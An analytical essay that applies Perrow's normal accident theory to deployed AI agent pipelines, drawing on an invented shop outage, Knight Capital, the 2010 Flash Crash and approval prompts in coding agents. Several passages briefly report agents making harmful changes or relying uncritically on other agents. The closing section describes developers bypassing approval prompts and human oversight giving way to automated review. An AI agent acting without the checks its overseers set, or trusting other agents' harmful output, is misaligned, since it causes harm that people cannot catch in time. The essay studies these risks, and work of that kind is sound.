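# How pressure for speed and low cost removes slack from deployed AI agent systems

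## What slack is and what Perrow said about economic pressure

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to run commands or send requests. Companies use agents to change software, run computer systems and answer customers. They often organize this work into an agent pipeline, a sequence of steps run by one or more agents and tools, in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. Agents work fast and at any hour, so the slow and expensive parts of a pipeline tend to be those around the agent, such as the wait before a change goes live, the person who approves it, the duplicate test and the engineer on call. Cutting these parts saves time and money, but it may also remove slack, which is the spare time, capacity, people or alternatives that let a system absorb a failure before it spreads.

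Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, gave a well-known account of why slack matters and why the drive for efficiency works against it. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, using cases from reactors, tankers, aircraft and chemical works. He sets it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1999), a revised edition of his 1984 book, and gives his economic claims most plainly in a later, much shorter encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*.

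### Four kinds of slack in one pipeline

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop runs on 40 servers that share one database. Each server may open up to 50 connections to the database, which accepts 5,000 in all. An agent receives a ticket about time-outs that some customers see at checkout. It finds that servers sometimes run out of connections, raises the limit in a configuration file from 50 to 200, and deploys the file to every server. The time-outs stop. On the next busy evening, the servers together try to open as many as 8,000 connections, the database rejects the excess, and checkout fails for a large share of customers.

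Waiting time could have absorbed this mistake. If the company had let the agent deploy to ten servers and then made it wait a day, ten servers at the new limit and thirty at the old one could have opened at most 3,500 connections, which the database can handle. An engineer who checked that evening's figures would have seen the count climbing and stopped the rollout. Waiting helps with errors whose effects appear late, as long as the wait is longer than the delay and somebody checks the figures.

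Spare capacity, by contrast, can absorb an error without anyone diagnosing it or making a decision. A database with room for 10,000 connections would have carried the whole error. That makes capacity valuable when nobody yet understands what has gone wrong, but it also hides the mistake, and the next change may use up the margin. Capacity that is meant to be spare may also be used up before it is needed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied one personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks of continuous operation. After the system cut off its main model provider, daytime jobs used up the backup provider's free quota, and an evening job failed two days in a row as a result.

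An independent check is a test or a second person examining the change. A blocking check makes the deployment wait for the result. A non-blocking check runs during or after the deployment, so it can report or limit the harm but may not prevent it. Checks absorb errors that the agent cannot see in its own work, such as ignorance of the 5,000 limit, but only to the extent that they are independent. A second agent that reads the first agent's summary and accepts it adds little. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a version of this problem called "strong coupling", in which agents rely on other agents even when those agents' actions do harm, and the error grows. People therefore end up supplying much of the independence. According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), humans increasingly coordinate and verify the work as the number of interacting agents rises. Cutting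 staff can therefore remove checks even if the list of checks stays the same.

Alternative ways to finish the job matter when the normal way has failed. An engineer can restore the old file by hand, send customers to a copy of the shop in another region, or take orders by telephone, but only if somebody still knows how to do these things.

The costs of all four appear in every month's accounts, but the benefits appear only when something goes wrong, and even then nobody may notice that spare capacity was needed.

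### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Coupling, one of the two dimensions along which Perrow sorted systems, is how quickly and surely trouble in one part reaches the next. He took the word from mechanics. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes his definition of tight coupling from the book as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In *Accidents, Normal* he breaks tight coupling into six traits. The table compares them with the shop's pipeline in the version where the agent deploys everywhere at once.

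| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | The shop's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Delays not possible | Delays possible | The ticket could wait a day, but no step makes it wait |
| Fixed order of steps | Order can change | Read, edit, deploy, always in that order |
| One method only | Alternative methods | Engineers can still make the change by hand |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment, personnel | Slack possible | Room for 3,000 more connections, against a change that could demand 6,000 |
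| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also available by luck | Whatever tests and limits the company wrote beforehand |
| Substitutes few and planned | Substitutes found on the spot | The old configuration file, if someone kept it |

The pipeline is fairly tightly coupled, but the first row shows a difference from a chemical plant, because a configuration change can wait until an operator is free and a chemical reaction cannot. Most of the tight coupling comes from how the company chose to run the pipeline, and it could reverse that choice tomorrow if it accepted slower tickets.

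Perrow uses "interactive complexity" to describe interactions between parts that fall outside the normal production sequence and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. These interactions are either unplanned or planned but unfamiliar. Features that cause them include physical proximity, interconnected subsystems, feedback loops, controls that affect each other, indirect information about the state of the process, and common-mode connections, where one component serves several others and its failure affects them all.

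The shop has several of these. Its billing service uses the same database as checkout, so invoices stop too, though billing wasn't in the ticket. The monitoring screen also stores its readings there, so it freezes on the last normal reading. There may also be a feedback loop, in which new tickets arrive about time-outs and the agent raises the limit to 400 because it recognises a fault it has fixed before.

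In one incident that Wu documents from a real agent system, an agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes into a file with an ordinary-looking name. The surrounding software reserved that file for control purposes, and text in it switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with only an acknowledgment code. Another component removed such codes from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies for 13 hours, even though every component worked as its designers intended.

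A system with both properties can have what Perrow called a system accident, or "normal accident", in which several small failures interact in a way nobody expected and defeat the safeguards. His model was Three Mile Island, where four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and operators could have handled any one of the four easily. "Normal" describes the character of the system, not how often such accidents happen, and Perrow thought they were rare. He also warned that both properties are matters of degree, and that even in complex systems most interactions are linear, meaning planned, visible and in sequence.

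Perrow's chart sorts systems by whether their interactions are linear or complex and whether their coupling is tight or loose. Nuclear plants and aircraft are complex and tightly coupled, dams are linear and tightly coupled, and assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled. Universities and research firms are complex but loosely coupled. Many of their parts can interact, but a late decision or an absent colleague rarely causes a failure. A software company whose engineers take three days over a configuration change probably belongs near the research firms. If an agent makes the change in four minutes instead, the system is just as complex but no longer loosely coupled.

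### Three claims about economics

Perrow made three claims about economic pressure, and they need different kinds of evidence. He did not write that competition causes system accidents.

Perrow's most basic point about economic pressure is that tight coupling can be the cheapest and fastest way to run a system. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that it "may be required to ensure the most economical operation" and the highest throughput. He adds that designers sometimes introduce complex interactions for efficiency too, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. His example is Canada's nuclear reactors, which were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American design began as a smaller navy reactor, which electric utilities scaled up to reduce unit costs. Perrow's engineering critics Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009)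 agree in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, sometimes too inefficient to do the job acceptably. Because this is a claim about design, it would apply to a state monopoly as much as to a firm with competitors.

Perrow's claim about competition is narrower. He observes that in the United States more of the risky systems now belong to private operators who face competitive demands to run them "hotter, faster, bigger". His evidence is suggestive at best. Accidents were rising in petrochemical plants, "apparently" because the firms gave the riskiest maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced and badly paid staff, whose deaths were not counted in the industry's own safety statistics. He also describes a large reinsurance company that found it earned more by moving premiums between currencies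 than by choosing safe properties to insure, so it enlarged its trading staff and cut its property inspectors. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but trading gains more than covered them, and the public bore the rest, which Perrow calls the socialization of risk. This is his most telling case about slack because the company removed an outside check on other people's plants and profited.

Perrow's remaining claim is that production pressure, the pressure on the people running a system to deliver more, faster or more cheaply, makes accidents more likely. In the encyclopedia entry, he writes that it greatly increases the opportunities for small failures that can then interact, and he does not confine this to tight and complex systems. In the book, he adds another mechanism in his account of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*. The captain had learned that if he missed high water at the port, he would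 wait five days for the next suitable tide, and he needed four hours beforehand to shift cargo. He took a passage through the Scilly Islands that saved about six hours. He met fishing boats, turned late at full speed, and then found that he had left the helm on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow writes that "We simply don't know why he did various things", but he concludes that production pressure contributed to a decision that brought hazards closer and reduced the available slack, and so moved the voyage toward the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart.

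Either mechanism can occur without the other. A hurried agent operator who writes sloppier instructions causes more small failures but leaves the slack unchanged. An operator who cancels the day's wait between the first ten servers and the other thirty causes no new failure, but removes the slack that would have contained the next one.

### What the theory leaves open

People who cite Perrow on economic pressure often leave out two of his qualifications. The first is that the quintessential system accident happens without production pressure. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that the designers, managers and operators have done nothing seriously wrong in such an accident, and that the cause lies in the system's structure. He therefore does not count the *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters as true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. If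 investigators of the shop's outage discover that management had abolished a review to hit a target, they have a reason to call the outage preventable. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, a review of the book, Collins remarks on how much of it criticises management and production pressure, given that its thesis requires neither. That criticism is still the part that applies to companies deploying agents, and the argument about slack does not depend on whether some accidents are inevitable.

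As a second qualification, Perrow held that many systems began as complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them became more linear, more loosely coupled, or both. The jet engine, for example, has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. When computers failed in many places at the start of 2000, the failures did not spread, which led Perrow to write that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

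Economic pressure can be resisted, as Perrow's favourite example of loosening, air traffic control, shows. In the afterword to the 1999 edition, he concedes that he had misjudged what controllers care about. The journalist William Langewiesche found that they judged themselves by how much traffic they could pack into the landing slots. The pressure to deliver was strong, but the separation rules held. This case suggests that slack lasts under pressure when a rule fixes the amount and the people at work cannot gradually trade it away.

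Where no such rule exists, people can use a safety improvement to go faster instead. Collins highlights Perrow's account of radar at sea. Ships that used to slow down or stop in fog began to steam through it once they had radar, and the number of "radar-assisted collisions" grew as more ships did so.

### The objection that safeguards cause accidents

A critic might reply that much of this slack never protected the system. Every safeguard adds a part that can fail in its own ways and is connected to other parts, so removing one can make the system safer.

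Perrow argued that precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. His publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an even clearer example. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

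The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument from equipment to people. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites, as American officials wanted to do after the attacks of September 11, might reduce security. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons. First, backups may share a weakness, as when damage to one part of a DC-10's fuselage cut all three of its hydraulic lines. Second, people shirk when they know that others are checking the same thing. More than 100 reviewers looked at NASA's Genesis spacecraft, and it still crashed, apparently with switches installed upside down. Third, people overcompensate, taking more risk because a backup exists.

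All three apply to the shop. Two engineers who must both approve the agent's change may each skim it and trust the other to check it carefully. Both may rely on the same outdated page about the database's limit. Their manager, reassured by two approvals, may let the agent attempt larger changes.

How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this by changing one of Sagan's assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each further guard lowers the effectiveness of every member of the force by 15 percentage points. If *n* guards each have effectiveness *e* and succeed or fail independently, the effectiveness of the whole force is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards are then 84 percent effective together, four are 76 percent effective, and six are completely ineffective.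 Bunn instead assumed that each further guard reduces every member's effectiveness by 15 percent of its previous level. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines gently as more are added. If the reduction is 5 percent, five guards are more than 99 percent effective. Shirking could therefore make a large force useless, slightly less effective than a smaller one, or nearly perfect, and we can't tell which by reasoning from first principles. Bunn proposed staging mock attacks on guard forces of different sizes to measure how well each performs.

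A second reply is that redundancy is only one way to add safety. Dulac and colleagues rank it among the least effective and most costly ways, below eliminating the hazard, simplifying the design, decoupling the parts, and adding interlocks that make the dangerous action impossible. For the shop, an automatic check that rejects any limit above 125 connections per server would add more safety than a third reviewer, because 40 servers with 125 connections each reach the database's maximum of 5,000.

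Sagan's objection also applies more to some of the four kinds of slack than to others. It is strongest against independent checks, because checkers can shirk or share blind spots, and weak against a larger database. A day's wait adds no component, though it does leave two configurations running side by side, which creates a minor new interaction. The objection does establish that counting removed safeguards doesn't measure how much safety was lost, so someone has to find out what each safeguard did.

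### The objection that nobody can measure coupling

The other serious objection, from Leveson and colleagues, is that Perrow's definitions are vague and his placing of whole industries on a chart is arbitrary. His predictions suffer as a result. He put nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners very seldom crash. Mining and parts of manufacturing, which he rated lower, have bad safety records. Designs also differ within an industry. For instance, spacecraft engineers use conservative, loosely coupled designs, although Perrow put space missions among the tightly coupled systems.

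Worse, the reasoning may run in a circle. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tight a system was from how often it had accidents. Air traffic control has few, so it "must" be loose, and then one looks for signs of looseness. Leveson and colleagues agree that air traffic control is loose, but they say so because they can point to the design: separate sectors, limited handovers, and enough distance between aircraft for a controller's mistake to be put right in time. (The rival school of high reliability theory had cited the same system as a tight one that good organization kept safe.)

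They also object that Perrow treats accidents as starting from failures. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software both performed as specified. The legs sent a spurious signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted it as touchdown and shut off the engines. Wu's silent 13 hours followed the same pattern. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Perrow and Leveson to AI systems, criticizes many approaches in that field for confusing safety with improved functionality. An agent that closes tickets with fewer errors could still be part of a less safe operation.

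Others have gone further in criticizing normal accident theory. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, judges that it covers only a very small category of accidents and is wrong in some crucial respects. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports the criticism that the theory offers no criteria for quantifying complexity. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it probably is not, because a long safe record never rules out a future accident and because whether an event counts as a normal accident can depend on where one draws the system's boundary.

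These criticisms seriously weaken the thesis that accidents are inevitable in certain industries. They do less damage to the claim about slack, and Leveson and colleagues themselves suggest how to fix it, by measuring coupling in the design of a particular system before anything goes wrong. One study came close to doing this for the economic claim. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, compared the resources available to 70 American petroleum refineries with their accidental releases of hazardous substances from 1993 to 1997. The results could have contradicted the economic claim, but the relationship was statistically significant (p = .01). Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the needs of the process. However, this is a correlation within one industry, and the age of the refineries could partly explain it. Poorer refineries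 may also be older, and Perrow quotes related research in which the largest and most complex refineries were the oldest.

An agent pipeline is easier to measure than a refinery. Whether or not there has been an accident, its operator can record how many minutes a change takes to reach the last server, how many spare connections the database has at the evening peak, and how long it takes to restore the old file.

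### Effective checks and nominal ones

The hardest thing to measure is whether a check works. A nominal check, which procedure requires but which rarely stops a bad action, looks the same from outside as an effective check, which does stop it. Perrow mentions a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas release. Afterwards, the same agency described the plant as an accident waiting to happen. Either the inspection had been nominal or the second verdict was hindsight, and the release alone doesn't show which.

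Software can also contain safeguards that protect nothing. By the end of Wu's study, the assistant system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated governance checks, which verify that the system still obeys its own rules. For months, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time, because their real content sat in a field that the program never read. Deleting them during those months would not have reduced protection. The fault surfaced only because Wu routinely tested each new check by deliberately committing the violation it was supposed to catch, and one day a check passed despite the violation.

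Some of the most useful slack in that system was not listed as a safeguard. People noticed roughly 70 percent of the silent failures by reading the output as ordinary users would, partly in a weekly half-hour set aside for it. A manager looking for savings would have found that half-hour long before the 67 empty checks. Automated tests caught almost none of the silent failures, partly because any failure a test had caught would not have entered the collection. An audit of 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, while the checks added afterwards would have blocked a repeat of 13. These figures come from one system with one owner, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

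Pressure can also make a check ineffective even though it remains in the procedure and on the diagram. Norman adds a fourth mechanism to Sagan's three, in which the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of finishing the job, for example by propping locked doors open with waste baskets.

Suppose the shop stops requiring a second engineer to review the agent's changes. Showing that pressure removed real slack would take four kinds of evidence. The first is what the review used to stop, taken from a log of rejected changes or, better, from a trial in which someone slips in faulty changes and counts how many the engineer catches. The second is a reason dating from the time of the decision, such as a target for closing tickets or a budget cut. If the company had instead tested the review and found that it caught nothing, ending it removed no slack. Third, faults of the kind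 the review used to stop should afterwards reach more servers or last longer. This has to be measured per change, because an agent that makes ten times as many changes will cause more trouble even if every check works as well as before. Fourth, nothing else, such as an automatic ceiling on connections, should have taken over the review's work. Without this evidence, an outage soon after the decision proves little, and so does a quiet year. If the company keeps the review but allows the engineer ninety seconds for each change, the log will still contain a signature every time, and only the trial with faulty changes can show what the review no longer catches.

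## Automated trading: the Knight Capital loss and the rules that restored delay

Stock markets removed people from the steps between deciding on a trade and executing it long before companies deployed AI agents. Until the mid-1990s, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, almost all US share trading needed direct human involvement, usually by telephone or on a trading floor. Most of it now happens on servers in five New Jersey data centers. Some of the failures that followed are publicly documented in detail, and regulators later restored some of the lost delay.

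### Why a faster order earned money

Suppose a dealer is offering to sell a share at $20.02 when the price of a related futures contract jumps in Chicago. The share is now worth about $20.05, but the offer stays open until the dealer cancels it. Two trading programs detect the jump and send orders to buy. The exchange fills the order that arrives first, and the other program gets nothing, whether it was a millisecond or a minute late. The dealer also needs to be fast, to cancel the offer before either order arrives.

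*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports signs of such profits in the trading records of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Over three days in May 2010, when high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2010) puts high-frequency trading firms' 2008 profits at about $21 billion. Every 100 miles between a firm's server and the exchange added about a millisecond of delay, so firms put their servers beside the exchange's.

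People are too slow to compete in high-speed trading. The fastest human reaction, to a sudden sound, takes around 140 milliseconds, according to the London Review of Books' *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, and reading an order takes far longer. But slower trading had given people a chance to catch mistakes. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how, in paper-based trading, each person who passed an order along would look at it and, knowing the current price, judge whether somebody had made a clerical error. This check was a by-product of slow trading and disappeared as trading sped up. It also disappeared because the flow of market data outgrew what people could process after US share prices moved from fractions to pennies in 2000.

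Software can check an order's price and size against fixed limits much faster than a person can, but the check still delays the order. Some brokers therefore sold "naked" access, which sent customers' orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks beforehand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, banned the practice with its rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 percent of daily US share volume. The futures broker MF Global had removed trade limits to speed up trading, and in February 2008 it lost $141.5 million to a rogue trader whom those limits might have stopped.

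Researchers at the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 people at technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearinghouses. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they ran fewer checks on some strategies than on others to reduce delay. A few put altered code into live use within minutes. This is direct evidence that the pursuit of speed weakened checks, although the sample was small and the study did not link specific losses to missing checks.

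The evidence about competition between brokers is weaker. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of its risks, and the SEC warned that, without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could compel them to offer it. The SEC made this forecast in support of the rule, which ended the practice before the forecast could be tested.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker and trading firm that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, describes what happened on 1 August 2012. The problem began in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

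Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the part of the code that counted the shares already traded and signaled Power Peg when to stop. They did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched it on again, it would send orders without stopping.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight intended its new code to replace the old Power Peg code, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but one technician missed the last of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review. A review would have taken little effort, since there were only eight servers to compare. The rollout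 took several days, but waiting could not expose the error because the old code apparently did no harm until orders carrying the flag arrived on 1 August.

At about 8:01 that morning, early orders for the new program reached the router, and an internal system began sending emails that identified the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The emails gave an accurate warning almost an hour and a half before the open, but nobody at Knight was responsible for acting on it.

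When the market opened, the eighth server began processing 212 customer orders and kept sending out new purchases and sales. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers already had their shares, but did not pass this on to the router. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, although this was the last point where a blocking check could have helped. Knight had a cap on prices, but it did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included all 212.

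The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order, so it was a nominal check. Knight's positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen soon after the opening. The screen was a poor non-blocking check because it raised no alarms, did not show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

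Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Reverting is the usual response when a new version fails, but the previous version contained the fault, so more orders triggered Power Peg.

The orders continued for about 45 minutes and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The only slack left to absorb the loss was the firm's own capital, and the loss brought it close to bankruptcy. By July 2013 it had merged with a competitor.

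Perrow would probably not have called the Knight Capital loss a system accident, because it was so easily avoidable. Several small failures did interact, as they do in his account of such accidents, but the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss.

### Whether economic pressure removed Knight's slack

The SEC's order gives no evidence that pressure for speed or low cost caused the gaps in Knight's controls. In its account of the facts, the SEC does not attribute any of them to a budget cut, a staffing decision or a wish for faster orders. Knight had never required a second review of router installations, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code. The SEC does write, as a general principle, that brokers must invest appropriate resources in technology and compliance.

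Two details are consistent with economic pressure having played a part. The regulator approved the exchange's new program on 3 July, which left brokers four weeks to prepare if they wanted these orders from the first day. Knight also used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build them, but it had not built one for the router. It may have left this out to save money or avoid microseconds of delay, or it may have simply overlooked it.

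The SEC did not address economic pressure in its order, but such pressure may still have played a part. The SEC had to establish that Knight broke a rule, which it could do without asking why, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The MF Global loss and the Chicago interviews are therefore better evidence that economic pressure removes slack than the more famous Knight case is. Knight's loss does clearly show how quickly an ordinary mistake can become ruinous when a system has no slack, whatever the reason.

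### Why the market access rule did not prevent the loss

Knight was already subject to the market access rule, which banned naked access. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011, and its capital limits followed in November, eight months before the loss. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach the exchange, and to reject those that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and those that look mistaken or duplicated. A working version of either check would have stopped Knight's router early.

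The SEC had described a similar accident when it adopted the rule. A faulty program that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could enter $720 million worth of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes.

Knight complied only superficially. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to establish that they existed. When a trading desk used test data in the live market in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that problem but did not investigate further. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate required by the rule without noticing a drafting error. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that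 its controls complied.

The SEC's expectations may have encouraged this. It predicted that existing controls would in many cases largely satisfy the rule, and it estimated an average initial technology cost of $51,000 per broker. Firms that commented on the proposal gave figures between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year, though they had an interest in making the rule look expensive. The rule also left the details to each broker, because a broker for small investors needs different controls from one that serves high-speed traders. This flexibility was reasonable, but it allowed Knight to count controls without testing them against the failures they were supposed to catch, as Wu did with the governance checks.

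Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3 percent of what the accident had already cost. Fear of the regulator can hardly have added much to the enormous financial reason Knight already had to keep its router under control, and the firm apparently did not know that it had failed to do so.

The rule prohibited naked access for every broker, which removed the competitive pressure to offer it. The SEC accepted that this would slow orders and might reduce trading, and one commenter warned that some small trading firms could not survive the extra delay. It is hard to establish how many accidents the rule has prevented. More than a year after it took effect, the Chicago Fed reported that some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which might not stop every mistaken order.

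### The crash of 6 May 2010 and the trading halts that followed

Standing offers to buy are another kind of slack, and they nearly ran out on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. According to the official account, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to match 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Volume rose as prices fell, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1 percent of that morning's standing offers to buy remained.

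The market was short of spare capacity. It depended on intermediaries, firms that buy from a hurried seller and sell again soon afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts in the four days studied. Their paper cites a model in which staying in the market continuously costs money, so dealers choose a capacity too small for a large and sudden sale. If the model is right, economic pressure had kept spare capacity low from the start.

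At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until an auction set a new starting price. The pause was too short for an investigation, but it gave buyers time to return. Prices then stabilized, and by 3:08 they had almost recovered.

Other pauses that day did harm. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) analyzes the crash as a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Technical delays at the New York Stock Exchange made prices look unreliable, so many trading programs stopped trading, as designed. This protected each firm but left the market with fewer buyers. Orders diverted from New York also overwhelmed Nasdaq's systems. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 300 stocks and funds traded at prices at least 60 percent away from their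 2:40 prices.

The difference may be due to how much of the market each pause covered. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so the five-second pause stopped all of it at once. Shares trade on many exchanges, so when one firm or exchange stops, the others continue with fewer buyers.

In May 2012 the SEC approved price bands for individual stocks, which block trades at prices too far from the stock's recent average, and revised rules for halting the whole market. Under the revised rules, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 now stops share trading on all US exchanges for 15 minutes.

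The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when they took effect four times in ten days. According to Westlaw Journal, prices recovered slightly after each of the first three halts, then fell further by the end of the day. A halt gives traders time to take in bad news but doesn't change the news, so the later falls don't show that the halts failed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is more informative because it compares changes between groups of stocks. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of the hardest-hit stocks, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilize the market.

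Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, reported by Investment Executive, had similar results, including the wider gap after trading resumed. The federation represents the exchanges that carry out the halts, so its favourable verdict deserves some caution. Coverage also remained incomplete. Exchanges reopened at noticeably different times, and the trading firm Optiver notes in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that the coordinated rules do not apply before the regular opening.

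This evidence does not show that trading halts would contain another loss like Knight's. In March 2020 prices fell because of real news, whereas Knight's router traded because of an error. The SEC reported price moves above 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved. In many of the other stocks, a safeguard based on price moves would have had little to react to while the loss kept growing. Checks on the router's output would have caught the error much sooner.

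### Deliberate order delays

Some exchanges have also tried to make speed less profitable. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update certain prices before faster traders exploit outdated ones. The Chicago Fed's *A New Approach to Stock Market Execution* (2015) describes a Chicago Stock Exchange proposal for on-demand auctions, in which large orders could trade together and arriving first would matter less.

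These delays are too short to bring back human review. The IEX delay is 350 microseconds, 400 times shorter than the fastest human reaction. The delays could protect automated checks indirectly, because a firm loses less by running a check when a few microseconds no longer decide who gets the trade. This is a prediction based on incentives, and confirming it would require evidence that firms run more checks on such exchanges, not only that the gap between fast and slow traders has narrowed.

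### How far the comparison with agents goes

Most trading programs follow rules that people wrote, although Min and Borch report that machine learning is becoming more common. A trading program's worst mistakes are often measurable, such as too many orders or too large a position, so a simple limit can catch them. An agent's mistake can be harder to distinguish from good work. In the invented online shop, a limit on database connections would have caught the error, but no comparable number shows whether an agent has misunderstood a customer's contract or deleted the wrong half of a program.

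Trades are also hard to reverse. Exchanges cancel some clearly erroneous ones, but Knight had to bear the loss on its positions. A company can often restore a file that an agent has changed, so checking the change beforehand matters less, provided that the old version still works and somebody notices in time. But an agent's payments and messages to customers, like trades, are hard to reverse.

The largest difference between automated trading and agent deployment is who can restore slack. The SEC could bind about 1,375 brokers with one rule, and a check on an exchange's servers delays every order there equally. Even so, the Chicago Fed warned in 2010 that restrictions in one country might drive trading firms to another. Companies that deploy agents work in many industries and do not all send their actions through a few exchanges. They also value speed for a different reason. Traders need to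 be faster than each other, so if every order arrives a millisecond later, the same trader still wins. But a company that waits a day before each software change gets its changes a day later, even if all its competitors wait too.

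## Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write and run software for a developer, and many times an hour they face a tradeoff between speed and checking. Each stop to ask for permission may last only seconds, but a long session can contain hundreds of them, and if the developer is away, the agent does nothing until the developer returns. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the AI companies behind two widely used coding agents, introduced automatic checks that replace most of these stops. Whether this removed slack depends on how many bad actions developers used to catch when agents asked for permission.

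### Prompts and the ways around them

In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads a project's files freely but shows a prompt and waits for the user to approve or reject most edits, commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default in March 2026 required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

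A developer who tires of answering approval prompts can choose "don't ask again" for a command, write an allow-rule that approves a whole class of commands, or start the agent in a mode that skips permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5 percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

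OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority let the company's agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python" without asking for approval. As with Norman's propped-open doors, the check remains but no longer applies to the commands that could do the most damage.

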